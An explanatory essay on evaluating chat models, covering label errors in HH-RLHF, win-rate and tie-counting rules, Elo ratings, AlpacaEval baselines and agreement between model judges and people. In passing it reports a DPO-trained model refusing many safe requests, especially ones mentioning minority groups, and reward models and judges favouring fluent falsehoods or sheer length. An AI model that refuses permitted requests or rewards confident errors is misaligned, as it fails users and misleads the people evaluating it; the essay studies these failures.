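The number of wrong labels depends on which group was wrong when the researchers and workers disagreed. If the researchers were always right, 63% of the workers' labels were correct. If both groups were right equally often and made their mistakes independently, the proportion of correct labels, a, satisfies a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63, so a is about 75%. (This assumes that each pair has a better response, which may not be true of the two questions about running.) A perfect reward model, one that always recognised the better response, would therefore score between 63% and 75% on such labels. The Qwen model's 68% may be close to that, although it looks poor by itself.

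A reward model could also score higher than a perfect one by learning the workers' mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models agreed with the workers more than the researchers did, as you would expect from models trained to predict the workers' choices.

Later audits used models to look for wrong labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, which on average scored the rejected response higher in about 25% of the pairs they were trained on. The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. Its labels matched the human labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs whose human labels the reward models supported most strongly, but for only 16.4% of the 500 with the least support. A reward model trained only on the least supported tenth of the training data did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels in the bottom fifth improved performance. This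 is fairly good evidence that many of these labels are mistakes rather than unusual opinions.

The most recent of these audits, by Song and colleagues, covers the test pairs themselves. They flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs because their labels seemed odd given similar conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each flagged pair with a similar one and found 191 wrong labels. It also found fault with 18.4% of pairs picked at random, which would mean over 1,500 faulty pairs in the whole test set.

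But the auditors weren't very consistent either. When Song and colleagues repeated the audit with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, any two of the three models gave the same verdict on only 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on just 38 of the errors. The models differed mostly in their threshold for calling a label wrong. Without new human judgments, we also can't rule out that the three share biases that people don't. Still, the estimates are fairly close, and between a fifth and a third of the labels are probably wrong or arbitrary. Song and colleagues also asked three other models which response was better, and these disagreed with the human labels about 37% of the time, the same rate as Anthropic's researchers.

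If a reward model is used to correct the labels, testing another reward model on them partly measures whether the two models agree. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels, flipped the labels on the 25% of HH-RLHF pairs where that model preferred the rejected response, and treated the result as the truth. A chat model trained on the flipped labels did better than one trained on the originals, so the change was probably an improvement overall.

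When a new model is scored by its win rate against the "chosen" response, a wrong label only means that the model is compared with the worse of two old responses. Often this makes little difference, since *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses than the datasets it was compared with. Every new model is also compared with the same responses, so their ranking should hardly change.

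#### Facts that nobody checked

Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with broken links. Clicking a link is one of the easiest checks, so the workers probably missed many subtler errors.

In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators examined 50 "chosen" responses to knowledge questions and found that over 40% were incorrect. With only 50 examples, the true rate could easily be 30% or 55%, and in some cases the rejected response may have been worse. Still, factual content is a large part of the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models' tendency to flatter users, picked out 18,064 HH-RLHF examples that involve a claim, and most of those claims were factual.

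A reward model can score well on such labels by preferring whatever sounds authoritative. Bai and colleagues tested this with an example they wrote, in which someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other is a fluent explanation that wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The reward models strongly preferred the fluent one.

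When a new model is scored by its win rate against the "chosen" responses, factual errors in those older responses make them easier to beat if the judge detects the errors. If it doesn't, a new model that answers "I don't know" may lose to a confident but false response.

#### Twenty people's interests

The concentration of work among a few workers is the one defect that affects every use of the data, because the same people wrote the prompts and chose between the responses. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that cooking, history and holidays are common topics in the helpfulness data, and that "oregano" and "squash" are among its characteristic words. These are good subjects for a chatbot, but 129 prompts from this source are less varied than 129 prompts from 129 people would be.

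The same few people probably supplied most of both the training pairs and the test pairs. A reward model that had learned the preferences of 20 particular workers would do well on the test pairs even if it predicted other people's choices badly.

#### The harmlessness half

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 "chosen" conversations from the red-teaming data, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

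| What the "chosen" conversation is like | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model declines, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the model writes nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model does what the worker wanted, or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

So the "harmless" response was usually either a failure or the less harmful of two bad responses. This follows from how Anthropic collected the data. Nearly all of these responses came from the earliest model, and the worker continued each conversation with the more harmful response. Only one person classified each conversation, and another reader might classify some differently, but the acceptable group would have to be several times larger to change this conclusion.

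A reward model can therefore do well on these pairs by preferring confused responses to compliant ones. Chehbouni and colleagues showed the effect on chat models by training three small ones with DPO, either on the helpfulness data alone or on the full dataset. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 61% of unsafe requests, up from almost none. It also refused 34% of safe ones, and 20% of its responses contained the word "sorry". The refusal rate was 92% for safe questions that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% for those that mentioned older people. Words for some minority groups are more common in the red-teaming data, so the model had probably learned to treat the words themselves as a warning sign.

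These responses are very weak opponents in win rates against "chosen". Almost any current chat model can decline politely, which should beat both nonsense and a harmful response if the judge penalizes harm. A test that is half red teaming may give a high win rate to a model that has learned little except how to refuse. Anyone reporting such a win rate should at least give the two halves separately.

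AlpacaEval avoids these problems by taking only helpfulness prompts. HELM Instruct avoids the bad responses, but red-teaming prompts have another weakness, because Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while others asked whether time flows only forward or what you would write with alphabet soup. Answering the soup question is no evidence that a model is safe, but a simple average gives that response the same weight as a refusal to help with a murder.

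## How is a free-form response turned into a score?

A judge's verdict on one response may be a mark out of ten, a vote or a choice from a list of options. Researchers average hundreds of these verdicts to get the published score. Choices such as how much a tie counts and which model to use as the opponent can change that score greatly. For example, one version of Vicuna has a win rate of 82% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 7% on the second.

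### Vicuna's marks out of ten

The Vicuna Team collected responses to their 80 questions from Vicuna-13B and four other models. They then compared Vicuna with each of the others in four steps:

1. They put a question and both models' responses into a single prompt.
2. GPT-4 gave each response a score out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and explained its scores.
3. They added up each model's scores over the 80 questions, which gives a maximum of 800.
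4. They divided Vicuna's total by the other model's total.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The last row is the basis for the claim in the announcement's title that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT Quality". But GPT-4 scored Vicuna's response at least as high as ChatGPT's on only 36 of the 80 questions (45%).

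Both figures can be true because ChatGPT usually won by a small margin. It averaged 8.7 points per question and Vicuna averaged 8.0. A model that scored 8 on every question while its opponent scored 9 would lose every comparison but still earn 89% of its opponent's total.

Ratios like this make weak models look better than they are. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, got 74% of Vicuna's total, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Part of the reason is that the scale starts at 1. A model that got the lowest score on all 80 questions would still have 80 points, or 12% of ChatGPT's total.

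Vicuna's own total ranges from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca, although its 80 responses were presumably the same each time. That 66-point range is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT, and Vicuna's total against Alpaca is higher than ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 seems to have scored each response partly by comparison with the one beside it, so Vicuna did better next to weaker models. The scores are meaningful only within a pair, even though they look like absolute ratings.

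Researchers still use paired scores. In *RICo* (2025), GPT-4 scores two responses from 1 to 10 on the Vicuna questions, the Koala queries and three other sets. *RICo* uses these scores only to decide which response wins, which avoids the problem with ratios but discards the size of the difference. A prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) requires the judge to write an explanation before giving two ratings from 1 to 9, so the explanation can influence the ratings.

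### Koala's votes

Geng and colleagues showed each crowdworker a query and the responses of two unnamed models. The worker chose the better response or called them equally good, considering both quality and correctness.

On Koala's own 180 queries, the workers preferred Koala to Alpaca in nearly half of the cases and rated it at least as good in 70%. They rated Koala at least as good as ChatGPT in over half.

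Geng and colleagues also tested Koala-Distill, a version they trained mostly on ChatGPT's responses. The main version had more data, including HH-RLHF, and they expected it to be better. Koala-Distill did slightly better on both test sets, though they warn that the difference might not be significant.

"At least tied" is a generous measure because a tie counts as a success for both sides. Suppose Koala had won 20% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 32% and lost 48%. Koala would be at least tied in 52% of cases, and ChatGPT in 80%. Vicuna's 45% is the same kind of figure, so if there were any ties, its win rate against ChatGPT was below 45% when each tie is counted as half a win. These figures don't show that Koala was closer to ChatGPT than Vicuna was, because the questions and judges were different.

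### What a tie is worth

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) report the number of wins, ties and losses, so readers can see how much the treatment of ties matters. They trained a version of Alpaca on only the 9,229 of its 52,002 training examples that ChatGPT had rated most accurate. Three people compared its responses with the original Alpaca's on 160 prompts, 40 each from the Vicuna, Koala, Self-Instruct and WizardLM sets. By majority vote, the new model won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times.

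| How to report it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 63/160 | 39% |
| Ties count as half | (63 + 32)/160 | 59% |
| Leave ties out | 63/96 | 66% |
| Wins and ties | (63 + 64)/160 | 79% |

All four numbers are correct, so a paper could report the last one to make its result look more impressive. Counting a tie as half a win is the most sensible default because the two models' win rates then add up to 100%.

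Many recent papers instead report the "win score" mentioned earlier in connection with HH-RLHF, which Chen and colleagues also use. If W, T and L are the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and N is their total, then

win score = (W − L)/N + 1.

This win score is twice the usual win rate. Since N = W + T + L, the formula simplifies to (2W + T)/N, and half of that is (W + T/2)/N. The 160 human comparisons give a win score of 1.19, or a win rate of 59%.

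Halving these scores makes them easier to read. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average win score of 1.24 over five open-ended test sets for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. If it uses the same formula, the model won about 62% of the time against the same Llama model trained on the same dataset in a more ordinary way. On AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate was only 21%.

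### Combining two verdicts on the same pair

Judges often favour a response because of its position, so many researchers have the judge assess every pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time. They then need a rule for combining the two verdicts into one result.

Chen and colleagues count a win if the model wins in both orders, or wins in one and ties in the other. One win and one loss make a tie. *RICo* uses the same rule. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) is stricter. It requires a model to win in both orders and counts everything else as a tie. In a version with two judges, the model has to win all four verdicts. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards every pair where the two verdicts differ, then divides the wins by the number of pairs left.

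Here is what the three rules do to the same 100 invented questions:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Questions | Lenient rule | Strict rule | Discarding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win and win | 40 | Win | Win | Win |
| Win and tie | 20 | Win | Tie | Discarded |
| Win and loss | 10 | Tie | Tie | Discarded |
| Tie and tie | 10 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Loss and loss | 20 | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| **Win rate** | | **70%** | **60%** | **57%** |

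The first two win rates count each tie as half a win. Under the discarding rule, ties stay in the total but count as a win for neither model, so this model gets 40/70, or 57%, and its opponent gets 20/70, or 29%. A reader who saw only the 57% might assume that the opponent had 43%.

In this example, scores differ by up to 13 points depending on the rule. For comparison, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 53 win-rate comparisons from published papers and found a median claimed improvement of 7.0 points. As with HH-RLHF, the choice of rule matters mainly when comparing win rates from different papers.

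Another option is to skip the rule and add up the verdicts. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) gives a candidate translation 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and sums the points over all opponents and both orders. A win in one order and a loss in the other cancel out, while a win and a tie count half as much as two wins. The paper traces the idea of comparing every candidate with every other to Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections in the thirteenth century. The range of possible totals depends on the number of candidates, though. It is −8 to 8 with five candidates and −38 to 38 with 20.

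A judge can also rate how much better one response is than another. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests whether models can come up with good hypotheses, has five verdicts. "Significantly better" is worth 1 point, "better" 0.75 and a tie 0.5, and the other response gets the remainder of the point. A model judged "better" on every question would therefore average 75%, while most other tests would give it 100%.

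### AlpacaEval's win rate

AlpacaEval automates the whole procedure. The developers had already stored the baseline model's responses, so anyone testing a new model only has to supply its responses to the 805 instructions. As *AlpacaEval* describes it, the original version then does the following for each instruction:

1. It pairs the new response with the baseline's response to the same instruction. If the two are identical, each model gets half a win.
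2. It looks for a stored verdict on this pair, and reuses it if there is one.
3. Otherwise, it puts the two responses in random order and asks GPT-4 to rank them.
4. It records a preference of 1 if GPT-4 ranked the baseline first, or 2 if GPT-4 ranked the new model first.

The win rate is the average preference minus 1. If GPT-4 prefers the new model on 567 of the 805 instructions, the average preference is 1.704 and the win rate is 70.4%, which is what the original Vicuna-13B got.

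The judge sees each pair in only one order, which halves the cost. If GPT-4 favours the first response, this helps the new model on about half of the instructions and hurts it on the others. The software chooses the order from the instruction itself, so every new model's response to a given instruction appears in the same position. Any advantage or disadvantage from the order therefore affects all the models in much the same way.

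AlpacaEval 2, which came out in January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The judge answers with a single token that names the better response, and the software reads off the probability that the judge gave to each possible answer. The win rate is the average probability for the new model. Suppose the probabilities on three instructions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Counting whole wins would give two out of three, or 67%, but the average is 57%. A narrow preference now counts for less than a clear one. (The documentation describes the recorded number as the probability that the judge prefers "output_1", the baseline's response. This must be a slip, because the win rate would then be the baseline's.)

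The same method works for ratings. In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) trained judge models to score single responses. They average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7, the result is 7.6 rather than 8.

### Elo ratings

A win rate describes a model's performance against one opponent. *Elo ratings*, which Bai and colleagues used for versions of their assistant, give each model a single number that predicts its win rate against any other model with a rating. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

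1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With equal ratings this is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. To go from a win rate w to a difference in ratings, you can turn the formula round:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)).

For example, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of some conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the responses of their best model about 57% of the time. That is a lead of 49 points. (They warn that the result may not hold for real tasks.)

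The Elo formula uses the same curve that converts a difference in reward-model scores, d, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). One point of reward therefore equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, which is the conversion Bai and colleagues give.

With more than two models, researchers find the ratings that best predict all the results together, which is called fitting a *Bradley-Terry model*. This method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the results, which is sometimes false. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each gap is then 147 points, so A should beat C 84% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, perhaps because C is good at the things A is bad at, no set of ratings can match all three results. The fitted ratings will be a compromise, and readers can't see the mismatch in a table that shows only the ratings.

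Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating changes no prediction. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the voting website's first leaderboard, ranked Vicuna-13B first with 1169 points. Seven weeks later, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023) listed it at 1061, well behind GPT-4 at 1227. The set of models in the table had changed, so the lower rating doesn't mean that Vicuna had got worse.

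In the June table, GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had 1130 points, so Vicuna's expected win rate against it was 40%. The table also gives scores out of 10 on MT-bench, for which GPT-4 marked each model's responses separately. Vicuna got 6.39 and GPT-3.5-turbo got 7.94, so Vicuna's score was 80% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. The questions differed from those in the launch evaluation, and the models may have changed slightly, but "92%", "80%", "45%" and "40%" all describe roughly the same gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

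Some recent benchmarks rescale the ratings to make them look more familiar. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) compares every pair of systems in both orders, fits a Bradley-Terry model and rescales the results to run from 0 to 100. A score of 0 presumably means last place among the systems tested, so a system that scored 0 might still be quite good. Comparing every pair of ten systems in both orders also takes 90 judgments per task, while comparing nine of them with a fixed baseline in one order takes only nine.

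### How the baseline sets the number

The formula can help explain why Vicuna did so much worse on AlpacaEval 2, which compares models with GPT-4 Turbo. The first version compared them with text-davinci-003, which GPT-4 Turbo beats 97.7% of the time. If a single rating captured each model's strength, we could predict a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from that figure and the model's win rate on the first version.

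The easiest way is to use odds. Version 1.3 of Vicuna-13B wins 82.11% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, so its odds are 82.11/17.89, or about 4.6 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo's odds against the same opponent are about 42.5 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives Vicuna odds of 0.108 to 1 against GPT-4 Turbo, which is a win rate of 10%. The table compares such predictions with the results that Ye and Ng list:

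| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | Prediction for AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.70% | 50% | 50.00% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 94.08% | 27% | 29.66% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 93.78% | 26% | 15.76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 93.42% | 25% | 14.13% |
| LLaMA2 Chat 70B | 92.66% | 23% | 13.87% |
| Claude 2 | 91.36% | 20% | 17.19% |
| Claude | 88.39% | 15% | 16.99% |
| Vicuna-13B v1.3 | 82.11% | 10% | 7.14% |

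So the stronger baseline can explain nearly all of Vicuna's fall from 82% to 7%. These predictions are rough because they depend heavily on GPT-4 Turbo's 97.7%. If that figure were half a point higher, Vicuna's predicted win rate would be 8%, and if it were half a point lower, 12%.

The change of baseline doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-4 did ten points worse than predicted and Yi-34B-Chat did slightly better, so two models that were almost level on the first version are far apart on the second. The ranking also changed, with Claude behind GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA2 Chat 70B on AlpacaEval 1 but ahead of all three on AlpacaEval 2. A new baseline alone couldn't reorder the models if the Elo assumption held, so either the assumption fails or the new judge and its probability-weighted verdicts made a difference. Differences in response length may also have contributed, and since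 March 2024 the leaderboard has by default shown a win rate adjusted for length.

The choice of baseline also affects which models the test can tell apart. On AlpacaEval 1, five quite different models score between 91% and 95%. The stronger baseline spreads these scores out but pushes those of weaker models closer together. LLaMA2 Chat 13B and Vicuna, for instance, score 7.70% and 7.14%.

### HELM Instruct's ratings on five criteria

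As an example of what comparisons leave out, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4's Elo rating of 1162 at the time didn't show whether it made things up 1% of the time or 50%. They also thought a single preference hides too much. One of their examples is a question about how to get the smell out of gym shoes. One response gives two suggestions in two sentences, and the other gives seven, with explanations. A judge who has to name the better response must decide whether the longer one's completeness matters more than the shorter one's concision.

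HELM Instruct has the judge rate each response separately for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The judge sees one instruction, one response and a multiple-choice question about one of these criteria, with five options scored from 1 to 5. The published scores are averages over the seven sources of prompts.

The tested models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta. The judges were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers from the data company Scale, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so GPT-4 and Claude rated their own responses as well as those of other models. The human and model judges got the same questions, but only the humans got extra guidelines with worked examples, because including these in every prompt would have cost too much.

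Two people from each platform rated every response. On Mechanical Turk, this cost $0.76 per response plus fees. Zhang and colleagues began with 19 workers who had done well in an earlier project and kept the 16 who scored above 85% on 17 test examples. A rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the researchers' own. That is lenient on a five-point scale, because someone who always answered 4 would be correct whenever the researchers had chosen 3, 4 or 5.

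The results, from early 2024, are now mainly of historical interest:

- GPT-4 was the best model overall. With five criteria and four judges there were 20 sets of average scores, and GPT-4 came top in ten of them.
- Claude v1.3 had the highest average for understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin.
- All four judges rated many of the models as close to perfect on some criteria, such as understandability.
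- The models had most room for improvement in helpfulness and conciseness. The two model judges were harsher than the people on both.

A single win rate can't show the second of these findings. The ratings no longer depend on an opponent, but they still depend on the judge, so a 4 for conciseness from GPT-4 may mean something different from a 4 from a crowdworker. An average rating also doesn't show how reliable GPT-4 is. A model averages 4 whether every response gets a 4 or three quarters get a 5 and the rest get a 1, but the second model is much riskier to use. None of the five criteria is accuracy, though a judge who noticed a false statement would presumably give a lower score for helpfulness.

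There is also newer evidence that ratings rank models less reliably than comparisons do. *Ask Which, Not How Good* had four model judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 tasks, in both orders. A single judge reached a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would mean that the differences in average scores came entirely from the systems. With unlimited tasks, it could have reached 0.986. When judges instead rated responses from 0 to 5, no number of tasks was enough to make a single judge sufficiently reliable, because more tasks don't remove a judge's quirks in using the scale. However, the comparison verdicts depended partly on which response came first, a source of error that separate ratings avoid.

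## Do judges agree with people, and people with one another?

On open-ended requests, a good model judge agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other, roughly two times in three when ties are allowed. A model judge can therefore replace a single crowdworker, but this doesn't show that its verdicts are right. Some of the disagreement seems to come from people wanting different things.

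### What "over 80% agreement" means

Zheng and colleagues ran one of the first systematic checks of whether model judges agree with people. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 questions in MT-bench and a follow-up to each. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of responses to at least 20 questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. GPT-4 also judged 3,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena that ordinary visitors had already voted on.

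Agreement here means the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The MT-bench figures below are for the first question in each conversation.

| Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a visitor, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 33% | 50% |

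The claim of "over 80%" comes from the last column, which leaves out every comparison where either side declared a tie. For GPT-4 and people on MT-bench, that removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons (36%). The reported percentages imply that GPT-4 and the person gave the same verdict in 66% of all comparisons and picked opposite winners in about 10%. In the other 24%, one picked a winner and the other declared a tie, so most of their disagreements were about whether either response was better. The people had instructions to use the tie button sparingly, so the number of ties depends partly on how each person understood "sparingly".

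Both columns are useful. The 85% is the better guide to how often GPT-4 will reverse a person's preference, while the 66% shows how well its votes could replace that person's. (The 63% for two people isn't comparable with the 63% agreement on HH-RLHF, which had no ties.)

Agreement also depends on how closely matched the models are. Even with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time for the most closely matched models, but nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Many of the comparisons were easy because they set a strong chatbot against LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. A developer comparing successive versions of a model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

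GPT-4's lead over people in the table (85% against 81%) is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared both GPT-4 and individual people with the majority vote. With ties included, a single person matched the majority 81% of the time and GPT-4 67%. This comparison seems to favour people, though, because each person's vote helps decide the majority.

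When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. Some of the original votes may have been careless, but people may also have been swayed by a fluent argument. Testing this would require showing some of them an equally fluent argument for the response GPT-4 had rejected.

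### How a judge can beat a person

*AlpacaEval* compares judges on about 650 instructions. For each one, four crowdworkers said which of the same two responses they preferred. The developers measured how well one person agrees with the others by a *leave-one-out* calculation:

1. Set aside one of the four votes.
2. Find the majority among the other three.
3. Check whether the vote set aside matches that majority.
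4. Do the same for each of the four votes, and average over all the instructions.

They scored model judges against the same majorities.

| Judge | Matches the majority of people | Matches its own usual verdict | Cost of 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 85.4% | $13.60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 91.8% | $0.40 |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 65.7% | $300 |
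| Claude | 65.3% | 81.5% | $3.30 |
| Always pick the longer response | 62.2% | 100% | Nothing |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 65.9% | $0.80 |

The middle two columns are the same for the crowdworker because "usual verdict" means the other people's verdict. With only 650 instructions, a difference of a point or two between judges means little.

It may seem odd that GPT-4 can predict people's preferences better than a person can. The reason is that a person's vote includes that person's own quirks and mistakes, while a steady judge only has to guess the popular choice. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular response with probability p. The majority of three people then picks it with probability

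m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

and a fourth person matches that majority with probability pm + (1 − p)(1 − m). If p is 0.74, m is 0.83 and the fourth person matches the majority 66% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. A judge that always picked the more popular response would match it 83% of the time.

By that standard, GPT-4's 69.2% is only slightly better than one crowdworker and well short of the 83% ceiling. The true ceiling is probably lower, because people agree much more often on some pairs than on others. In the extreme case, all four crowdworkers would agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and even a perfect judge would have an expected score of only 65.7%. So GPT-4 does better than a single person on this test, but we can't tell how much room it has to improve.

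GPT-4's inconsistency explains only part of its errors. When the developers took its most common verdict from four attempts, that verdict still differed from the most common human one on 28% of the instructions. They warn that this figure is probably too high, since four votes are too few to establish what people in general prefer. Inconsistency doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's errors either, because the model was about as inconsistent as a group of people but much worse at predicting their verdicts.

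Always picking the longer response, regardless of content, comes within 3.5 points of a crowdworker's agreement rate. This is the most worrying result in the table because a judge could reach nearly human-level agreement by favoring length alone, whatever the reason people choose longer responses.

### Single responses and averages

HELM Instruct's judges rated responses from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation. This is 1 if one judge's ratings rise in a straight line with the other's, and 0 if the two have no such relationship. On single responses, with all five criteria considered, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.48 to 0.72:

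| | Mechanical Turk workers | Scale workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single responses | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Claude v1.3, single responses | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, averages over each dataset | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The judges disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The models came closest to people on harmlessness and completeness.

Averaging raises the correlation because random errors partly cancel. Suppose that each rating equals the response's quality plus a random error, and that two judges make independent errors of the same typical size. If Q is the variance in quality and E is the variance of the errors, the correlation on single responses is

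Q/(Q + E).

With Q = 0.6 and E = 0.4, this is 0.6. Now average the ratings over groups of n responses. The error variance falls to E/n, and the correlation becomes

G/(G + E/n),

where G is the variance in average quality between the groups. G is usually much smaller than Q, because every group contains both good and bad responses. But if G is 0.05 and n is 100, the correlation is 0.05/0.054, or 0.93. The numbers are invented, but they show how judges who often disagree about a single response can give similar averages. If the groups hardly differed in quality, averaging would help much less.

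Some of the random error comes from the judge itself. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), model judges rated the same response ten times at a setting that makes their output vary, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. GPT-4 and Claude gave most responses full marks for understandability, while people gave lower marks more often. The two models were also consistently harsher on conciseness, as mentioned earlier. If a judge takes half a point off every response, its average will be half a point too low, however many responses it rates. The correlation won't show this error, because subtracting the same amount from every rating leaves it unchanged. This matters especially for HELM Instruct, since its ratings are meant to be absolute.

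Errors that favour particular models can also change the ranking. In AlpacaEval's table, Claude and the longer-response rule perform similarly on individual pairs, matching the majority 65.3% and 62.2% of the time. But when AlpacaEval used each to rank nine models, Claude's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.93 and the length rule's at only 0.27. The developers warn that nine models are too few for an exact figure, but the difference is large. The length rule's mistakes consistently favour models that write long responses, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

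Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a decent substitute for human judges over hundreds of examples but less reliable on any single one. That seems right for rankings, provided the judge has no strong preference for one model's style.

### Is the disagreement just noise?

A crowdworker who is tired or clicks the wrong button adds noise, which averages out with more votes. But two careful people may also disagree because one wants a quick answer and the other a thorough one. In that case, more votes would only measure more precisely how common each preference is among the judges.

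#### Requests that leave too much out

If judges disagree because they imagine different users, telling them about the user should make them agree more. Malaviya and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, where they added details such as a traveller's budget. Three people judged each pair of responses to 100 queries, and five model judges judged each pair for 1,881 queries. The table shows the average share of verdicts that matched the most common verdict, with a tie counting as a verdict.

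| Judges and models compared | No context | Context for the judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| People: Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 73% | 77% |
| People: Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 74% | 75% | 76% |
| Model judges: GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 69% | 78% | 75% |
| Model judges: Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 65% | 75% | 75% |
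| Model judges: Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 74% | 81% | 76% |

Agreement rose in every case. The increases were all statistically significant for model judges, but only one was for people (from 68% to 77%).

These percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. Three people who split two to one score 67%, and three people choosing at random would average between 63% and 75%, depending on how often they chose a tie. Without context, people agreed hardly more than they would have by chance. The models in each pair were next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time, so the low agreement fits Zhang's and Zheng's findings that individual verdicts are unreliable and close contests are hard to judge.

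Missing context explains some of the disagreement, but apparently not most of it, because people with context still didn't agree very much. The improvement may not be entirely due to knowing more about the user. People with context also had to check whether each response met each of the user's requirements, which could by itself make their verdicts more alike. This checking also seems to have changed what judges looked for, since both people and models gave fewer reasons to do with style, tone or length.

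A single score can also hide who benefits from a response. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary responses would be to different kinds of user. The ratings were higher for Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. This is only suggestive, because Gemini's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.65 for age but only 0.28 for income. If the pattern is real, judges from the favoured groups would overestimate how useful the responses are to everyone else.

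#### Questions with more than one reasonable verdict

One person can also think that two verdicts are equally defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy* and distinguish it from disagreement between people. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. If people have to answer "yes" or "no", two who find both readings defensible may choose different answers, and the data will wrongly show that they disagree.

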